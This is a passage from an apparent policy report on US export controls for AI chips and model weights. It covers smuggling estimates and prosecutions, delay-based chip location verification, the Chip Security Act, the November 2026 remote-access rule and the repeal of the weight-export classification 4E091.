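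The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and arrived at a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

The two estimates are close, but both depend on guesses about what smugglers hide. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in the first estimate, and nobody has proved that any of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

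Earlier work gives lower but overlapping figures. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a paper that estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024. Epoch AI gives the paper's central figure as 140,000. The evidence included 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS (2025) calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of Chinese sellers from this paper, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

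Trade statistics are a more independent check on smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain such a gap, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

The highest estimate comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which said in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* calculates that this would be about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million of the newer B200s. Either number would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range, because a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. But SemiAnalysis did not publish its chip counts or explain how it converted them into power,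 and its figure may include chips smuggled in 2026.

In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a nonfactor" and said that the diversion found in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Court cases include only what investigators have caught, so the total could be much larger.

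### The main prosecutions

In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a sales executive in Taiwan and a contractor over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, $510 million worth went on to China in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI infers from other passages that at least half of the total did. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived auditors with substitute servers carrying the labels of the real ones. A broker has since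 pleaded guilty in the case.

In a smaller case in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme. Those involved claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that need no licence, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*. They relabelled the chips with the name of an invented company and described them in the paperwork as generic computer parts.

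El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with documents that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in connection with 130 servers that contained Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, and were declared as shipments to Japan. The prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China.

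These cases show that investigators can reconstruct large shipments, but often long after the chips have gone. The charges came almost a year after the Supermicro deliveries named in the indictment.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company, founded in 2023, that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Its largest customer is Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed is alleged to have sent some of the chips themselves to China. Renting computing power to Alibaba is not alone evidence of smuggling, because companies widely treated such rentals as legal until November 2026.

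The main evidence that Megaspeed may have smuggled chips into China is that Nvidia could not find all the processors the company had imported. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, and that Nvidia's own checks had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, but could also be in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not check.

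According to the two departments' joint statement, Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 its agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singapore's police and interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but had announced no charges against the company or Alice Huang when the statement came out.

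A Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing, according to a New York Times report described in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave permission.

Nvidia's account has shifted. In December 2025 it said an internal review had found no evidence of diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026 Jensen Huang said the company had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed had deployed. At the December hearing he said Nvidia still had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was investigating, and that its general counsel had stopped sales after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections.

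The case became a political scandal in November 2026, after Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. The US attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on it, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair* reports that Singapore found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence, but said she had given inaccurate information. Singapore's wider investigation continues.

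On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to the Entity List. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports, citing a source, that Apex had paid Megaspeed and others about $4.2 billion in advance for computing power. Alibaba says that it will challenge the listing and that Apex never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.

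Despite the listing, Megaspeed may still be able to buy chips made outside the United States if no other US rule covers them. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports this argument from Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals. He pointed out that BIS had not applied the foreign direct product rule to the company.

### How location verification works

Inspectors could settle much of the Megaspeed dispute if they could check each chip's location. US authorities have already hidden tracking devices in selected shipments, according to an August 2025 Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But a device in the packaging can't locate the chips once someone has unpacked and resold them.

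A chip could report its own position by satellite navigation, but satellite signals are unreliable inside data centres and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. For those reasons IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, favours a method based on delay:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
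2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody could have prepared the reply in advance because the number is new.
3. The server stops the clock and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
4. Other servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

The calculation in the third step is:

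maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. Suppose a second server, 1,500 km from the first, gets its reply in 6 milliseconds. The chip must also be within 600 km of that server. On a flat map, the two circles overlap only in a strip about 100 km wide and 540 km long.

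Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum. IAPS estimates that such methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km. That is often enough for export controls, which require only that the chip is outside a forbidden country. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China, which is well over 1,000 km away. To rule out China for a chip in a Hanoi data centre, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, the server would have to be close by.

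The method is hard to cheat because a smuggler needs the chip to seem closer than it is. Delaying a reply only makes the chip seem further away, and no signal can exceed the physical speed limit. Some systems, however, estimate distance from typical internet delays, which include congestion. A smuggler with a private cable could send replies faster than those systems expect, making a chip seem closer than it is. Using only the physical speed limit avoids this problem but leaves a larger area in which the chip could be.

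The secret key is another weak point. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then run the chip in China and leave a device with the key in Malaysia, where it would respond on time. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. In small-scale tests, they correctly recognised up to 100% of chips.

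A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. A chip that does not reply to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet.

Somebody therefore has to follow up the results in person. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that delay-based checks backed by physical inspections are the most robust and feasible option. CSET expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and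 run for several years, while CSET calls the cost feasible "but non-trivial".

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, the same month as the Supermicro charges. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that supporters cited those charges, along with a committee finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

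*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, quotes the main provisions of the March text. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported or change hands abroad. The mechanism must be able to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with existing techniques. By the same deadline, Commerce would also have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or shows signs of tampering.

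Under the Act, Commerce could choose facility inspections or company attestations instead of delay-based checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections give a dishonest owner time to prepare, and argues that they should be random or at very short notice. The Supermicro case supports this concern, because the defendants allegedly had substitute servers ready for the auditors. In a delay-based check, those substitutes could not have signed replies with the missing chips' keys.

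Rehman also objects to the timeline. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirement. The March text also allows up to two years to study stronger mechanisms and another two years to require them. If Congress passes the law in December 2026 with those deadlines, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and the stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. The requirement would also do little about chips already in China.

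The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this.

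By then, Nvidia was already selling another version of the idea. In December 2025 it introduced monitoring software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covered more than 100,000 processors, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect or exactly how it would verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

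The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, although it does not show that the software would stop a determined smuggler. As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of the three chip bills in the final defence package. Eastland reported that the act would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so companies may be able to comply without delay-based checks.

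### Whether tracking makes chips less secure

Security agencies generally advise organisations to reduce their attack surface, meaning the ways an intruder could get in. A location function enlarges it by adding firmware (low-level software built into a device), a secret key and a channel to an outside server. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the firmware, steal the key to impersonate the chip, or break into the server to learn where the most valuable data centres are. Signed firmware and verified boot, which security guidance also recommends, reduce the firmware risk by letting a device run only code that its maker has approved.

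Monitoring software has already exposed data in this way. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 Nvidia processors through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet. The pages showed each chip's model and unique identifier. Nvidia, which makes the monitoring tool, has since fixed a serious flaw that let outsiders crash it. Thirty-two of the chips were B300s at Chinese internet addresses, although Lava cautioned that an address does not prove where the hardware is. The leak gave investigators a possible lead on smuggling, but it also gave attackers information about all the other operators.

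A function that can disable a chip is more dangerous than one that reports its location, because whoever gained control of it could shut down many data centres at once, including American ones if the same chips are sold in the United States. Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone turn it off remotely.

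Such suspicions can also reduce sales. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, and that Nvidia denied it. Customers in other countries may have the same worry. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

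Supporters answer that a chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to turn it off. IAPS says its design would let owners make verifiable claims about where their chips are, without allowing regulators to monitor them at will, and probably needs no new hardware. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the text explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which leaves open whether a company could add one voluntarily.

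The worry about later uses is also plausible. IAPS itself discusses "region locking", in which a chip would slow down or stop working if nobody could verify its location. Someone would have to build that function separately, but a network of trusted servers and signed replies would make it easier to add.

Nvidia's software has a more cautious design. It is open source, so customers can inspect it, and it reads data from the chips but cannot change how they run. Customers install and manage it themselves. When it launched, Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could decline to use it. The features that protect honest owners therefore also make the software easy for smugglers to avoid, unless Nvidia or the government makes using it a condition of buying the chips.

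## Renting computing power abroad and the security conditions on data centres

A chip that never leaves Malaysia can still do work for a company in Beijing, so location checks cannot stop remote access.

### Why renting escaped control

US export law covers goods, software and technology, and a company that rents computing power receives none of these from the provider. It sends its code and data to a data centre, where the chips run the code, and downloads the results, which may include the weights of a newly trained model. BIS long advised that the EAR did not cover this service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that companies widely cited this advice for cloud computing in general.

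The advice suited ordinary cloud services, such as website hosting, but fit AI poorly because the chip controls are meant to deny rivals computing power.

The headquarters rule of 2023 applied to advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" based in China. It did not specify whether chips in a Malaysian data centre were "for" a Chinese company that rented them, according to the National Law Review, and companies generally assumed they were not. As chip sales to China fell, demand rose in neighbouring countries, where operators such as Megaspeed supplied Chinese customers with computing power.

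Renting was also more convenient than smuggling. The operator could buy the chips openly and get them serviced, and the Chinese customer did not have to hide anything.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its answer in its last week in office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country in the world. It then relaxed that requirement according to where the buyer was based:

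- Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy chips for use in those places without a licence, once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- Restricted countries, and companies based in them, still faced a presumption of denial.
- For everywhere else, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, BIS would normally approve licences until a country had received 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s. BIS would then refuse further applications, although a government that promised to protect the chips could get up to twice as many.

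A buyer outside the restricted countries could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

Operators that wanted more could apply to become "validated end users" under a programme that BIS had opened to data centres in October 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded* explains that once an operator had met the programme's requirements, exporters could ship to it without a separate licence each time. The Diffusion Rule divided the programme in two.

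"Universal" status let a company from the United States or a partner country build data centres anywhere outside the restricted countries. The company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

"National" status was open to companies from most other countries, but each authorisation covered only one country. Each company's limit per country was set to rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to just over 5 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS set these limits to keep such data centres about a year behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

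The rule also limited renting, but only for the largest training runs. An authorised operator needed BIS's permission to rent out chips to train a model using more than 10^26 operations if the customer came from outside the United States and its partners. The rule also controlled the weights of such models. Renting chips for inference remained allowed, and BIS wrote that it would restrict such rentals only if it also restricted them at data centres in the United States.

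### The security standards

The Diffusion Rule was the fullest attempt so far to write cybersecurity standards into export law. Authorised operators had to meet the security controls required for FedRAMP High, the strictest tier in the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Those controls come from NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US government systems, and BIS required nine more from the same catalogue. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm each operator's compliance every year.

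The rule also made voluntary guidance a condition of supply. Operators had to follow "all best practices" in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA and its partners issued in April 2024, and take the actions recommended for the CISA security goals that the document refers to.

For the most advanced models, the operator had to store weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to limit how quickly data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights, directly or indirectly. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed connection. To copy a one-terabyte model in six months, a thief needs only about 63 kilobytes per second:

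1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so the stricter requirement would have applied to most useful interfaces.

The physical standards barred windows in rooms at the core of the data centre. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Operators also needed ways to detect tampering, a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and secure arrangements for shipping and disposal. They had to report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days.

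Everyone with unescorted access had to pass vetting. The rule excluded people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a restricted country, and required extra checks on people who had worked for companies based there. BIS would also examine who owned or influenced the operator, using criteria from the manual for contractors that handle classified information. The operator could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies.

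Operators had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would show that chips had not left the country. The rule's example was "ping times to nearby secure servers", which is the delay-based method that IAPS favours.

These conditions gave foreign operators a commercial reason to improve their security, which advice from an American agency does not. But operators that stayed within the small-order limit or relied on individual licences did not need authorised status, so they did not have to meet all the conditions.

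Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main technical, AI-specific and personnel requirements. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how many operators could have met the standards, what compliance would have cost, or whether it would have prevented theft.

For the next eighteen months, BIS relied mainly on advice about renting computing power. The National Law Review notes that in May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres larger than 10 megawatts. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so a site of that size can run several thousand of them.

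### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

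A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from restricted countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. As under the headquarters rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s:

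12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Newer chips reach it in much smaller numbers, as the National Law Review has worked out from manufacturers' performance figures:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

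The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer order each year without a licence. It is also far too low for training a leading model. 757 H100s running nonstop at their full 16-bit speed would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to restrict training. The new rule therefore also covers rentals for experiments, smaller models and inference.

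The rule counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several of its buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources or workloads as a single system, even if their only connection is digital.

BIS will review applications case by case. Chinese companies therefore have a better chance of renting chips in Singapore than of buying them for their own data centre there, since a purchase still faces a presumption of denial. The government may prefer renting because a provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips but not to chips the customer owns. But the rule still allows BIS to approve very large rentals.

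BIS also announced a new reading of its 2023 rule, under which chips were always "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or was the main remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that broke the rule, read this way, to report themselves. Many had relied on BIS's earlier advice and will be surprised that they were in violation.

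The 50% test catches some rentals below the new limit. If a Chinese company rents 400 of the 600 H100s in a small data centre, it uses only about 6.3 million TPP, but it is the main user, so the 2023 rule applies. If it rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a large data centre, it uses only 10% of the site, but its 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new limit.

### Existing rentals, recommender systems and added countries

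The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to companies from restricted countries, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. An operator already over the limit when the rule took effect has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue.

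Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems" is exempt. These systems rank or suggest products and content, for example in online shops and on social media. The exemption excludes anything that generates new text, images or software, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by stating that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence.

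The exemption will be hard to police even if BIS settles that contradiction, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the supplier reports only what the operator has told it.

Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only approved companies. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman.

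American companies and their subsidiaries can still receive chips in the five named countries without this licence, but they must respect the limit on renting to Chinese customers. Their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination. These reports should help BIS notice unusual purchases.

The rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. A foundry now needs a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to any destination unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". This affects designers in friendly countries too. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so their orders face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved the designer.

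### How the customer checks work

A chip supplier rarely knows who rents the chips from the data centre that bought them. Under the rule, the supplier should therefore obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to show it to BIS. The checks must establish whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. BIS included control as well as ownership so that Chinese companies could not escape through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

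If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows about a forbidden use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before shipping. Under ordinary export rules, a seller may benefit from knowing little about its customers, and this presumption removes much of that benefit. It also gives data centres a reason to cooperate, because an operator that keeps its customer list secret may be unable to buy more chips.

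The checks must also cover more than the customer who signs the contract. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's view that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. Read literally, this could include an Australian software company that rents chips in Sydney and sells a Chinese firm access to its model. BIS will probably have to narrow or explain the wording, because few data centres know who their customers' clients are.

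Katten recommends several steps to data-centre operators:

1. Identify each customer's real owners and look for links to restricted countries.
2. Ask what the customer will use the chips for, including whether it will train models.
3. Forbid restricted use and resale in the contract, and keep the right to audit, suspend or terminate the service.
4. Add up the computing power that each group of related customers uses across linked sites, and compare it with the limit.
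5. Have senior staff review any large customer with links to a restricted country before accepting it.

The firm gives similar advice to lenders that finance data centres. A bank that could lose money on a loan may check a borrower's customers more carefully than BIS can, especially before the data centre opens.

### Ways around the rule

The limit hampers large training runs more than other work. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres. Each rental would be below the limit, and the 50% test would not apply as long as the developer was not the main user of any site. It could not easily train one large model this way, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. But it could run separate experiments at each site, or serve the same finished model from all ten. If it did connect the sites, they might count as linked, but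 the ten operators would not necessarily know about each other.

Hidden ownership is a more serious weakness. A customer can register a company in Singapore with a local director and conceal who pays for it, much as smugglers do when they buy chips. Katten lists resellers and brokers with unclear customers among the warning signs. Under the rule, a data centre that refuses to answer questions also puts its supplier at risk, but false and plausible answers may protect the supplier, because it can show BIS that it asked.

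BIS has limited means of checking on data centres abroad. It cannot freely inspect one in Malaysia or Thailand, and needs the local government's help to do more than question the operator. Its strongest threat is to stop future chip deliveries. That should work on a company that plans to expand, but less well on one that already has the chips it needs and does little business with the United States. BIS's depleted licensing staff must also handle the new applications.

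The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, because BIS's authority depends on exports and chips installed there have not been exported. The National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover a company that rents computing power from an American site. A Chinese company's provider may therefore need a licence for 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not for the same number in Virginia. This gap is odd in a rule whose purpose is to deny computing power, although American authorities can investigate a provider in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia.

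### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers, and BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power involved none of these. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 Act to the use of controlled technology through cloud services. That support suggests that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill had some backing from both parties but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026.

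BIS's legal case is strongest for new shipments. It has long required licences for goods based on how the buyer will use them, and a chip on its way to a data centre abroad is plainly an export. Its case is weaker for chips already installed. When a data centre in Thailand accepts a Chinese tenant, nobody ships anything, and the operator may never have dealt with an American company. BIS argues that changing a chip's use to a forbidden one counts as a transfer within the country. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act supports every part of the rule, and notes that the 90-day provision does not identify which existing prohibition the required licence would lift.

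A court might therefore uphold the rule for new sales and reject it for existing rentals. Operators that depend on American chips may be reluctant to challenge it in court, since they need BIS's goodwill. The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the legal doubt if Congress passed it.

### What replaced the security standards

The November rule repealed the Diffusion Rule's security standards. It requires customer checks but sets no standards for guards, staff vetting, network security or the storage of model weights. The repeal also ended the authorisation for data centres that BIS had created in October 2024, as the National Law Review and Holland & Knight describe. That authorisation had let foreign operators obtain chips more easily by proving that they were secure.

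Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company building a data centre in Malaysia would have needed universal status, or a licence, to install a large number of chips there. Universal status required yearly outside assessments and staff vetting. The company now needs no destination licence, and its supplier's monthly report contains nothing about security.

Some security conditions remain elsewhere, but those on Chinese buyers of the H200 do not apply to data centres in third countries. BIS can also attach conditions to individual licences, but its published criteria for the five added countries concern American security interests and each country's export controls and cooperation, not the operator's own security.

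In exchange, the United States gained much tighter control over who may rent. The Diffusion Rule would have let Chinese companies rent chips for inference and for all but the largest training runs, except where the 2023 rule already prohibited it. The limit of 12 million TPP probably does more to slow Chinese developers than a requirement for windowless server rooms. But American developers also keep copies of their models in foreign data centres to serve customers there, and customer checks do little to protect those copies, because a bribed technician could steal a model even if the data centre screened every tenant correctly.

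Congress may restore part of what BIS removed, because the June 2026 version of the AI OVERWATCH Act includes security standards for "trusted" American companies. The bill would not give foreign operators the same incentive.

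## Protecting model weights and research know-how from theft

Chip controls make it slow and expensive to train a leading model, but a rival can avoid training one by stealing the finished weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to work that out from the weights. The main remaining cost is the chips to run the model.

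That cost depends on how many people use it. RAND put it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. (A thousand tokens make about 750 words.) Suppose that 1,000 intelligence analysts each use 100,000 tokens a day:

(1,000 × 100,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.005 = $500 a day

A public chatbot with 100 million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would cost $5 million a day to run. In about 16 days, its operator would spend as much as GPT-4 cost to train. Newer models may cost more or less to run, but serving the public would still cost far more than serving a small government user. Stolen weights therefore undo a chip control almost completely for the government user, but much less for a company serving a mass market. A rival would also need many chips to train a successor to the stolen model.

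Theft of model weights is hard to reverse because the thief can make unlimited copies. BIS also warned that anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and no foreign state is known to have been behind either leak.

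### Classification 4E091

In January 2025 BIS added model weights to the Commerce Control List under the code 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. This is the only general export control the United States has placed on weights. It covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

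BIS used the amount of computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. It set the threshold high because data centres around the world already held smaller models, and foreign developers offered their own.

Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any foreign country. BIS would normally approve applications for the 18 partner countries and refuse the rest, reasoning that a single diversion could put a model permanently in the wrong hands. An exception let companies from the United States and its partners hold weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards for storage and staff. Customers abroad could still use the models over a network.

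The control also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on advanced chips covered by US rules. A French developer that trained a very large model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced any of this. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule on remote access removed 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a measure on chips and servers and does not mention weights.

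A licence requirement does not stop theft, because thieves do not apply for licences. 4E091 would have helped by limiting how many copies of model weights developers kept abroad and setting security standards for those copies. Since 19 November 2026, no general export rule has specified how developers must guard them.

The older rules on embargoed countries and prohibited users may still apply to a particular transfer, and the government can issue an order to a single company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Otherwise, protection depends on each developer's security and on trade-secret law, which punishes theft after it happens.

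### Why published weights are outside export control

BIS treated published weights like other public information, so 4E091 exempted open-weight models no matter how much computation had gone into them. A developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model to a bank in Brazil, but not to publish the same model online.

This makes some sense, because a licence lets officials examine a particular buyer and destination, and a public download has no particular buyer or destination to examine. RAND similarly leaves published models out of its security advice because guarding any one copy achieves nothing once the weights are public.

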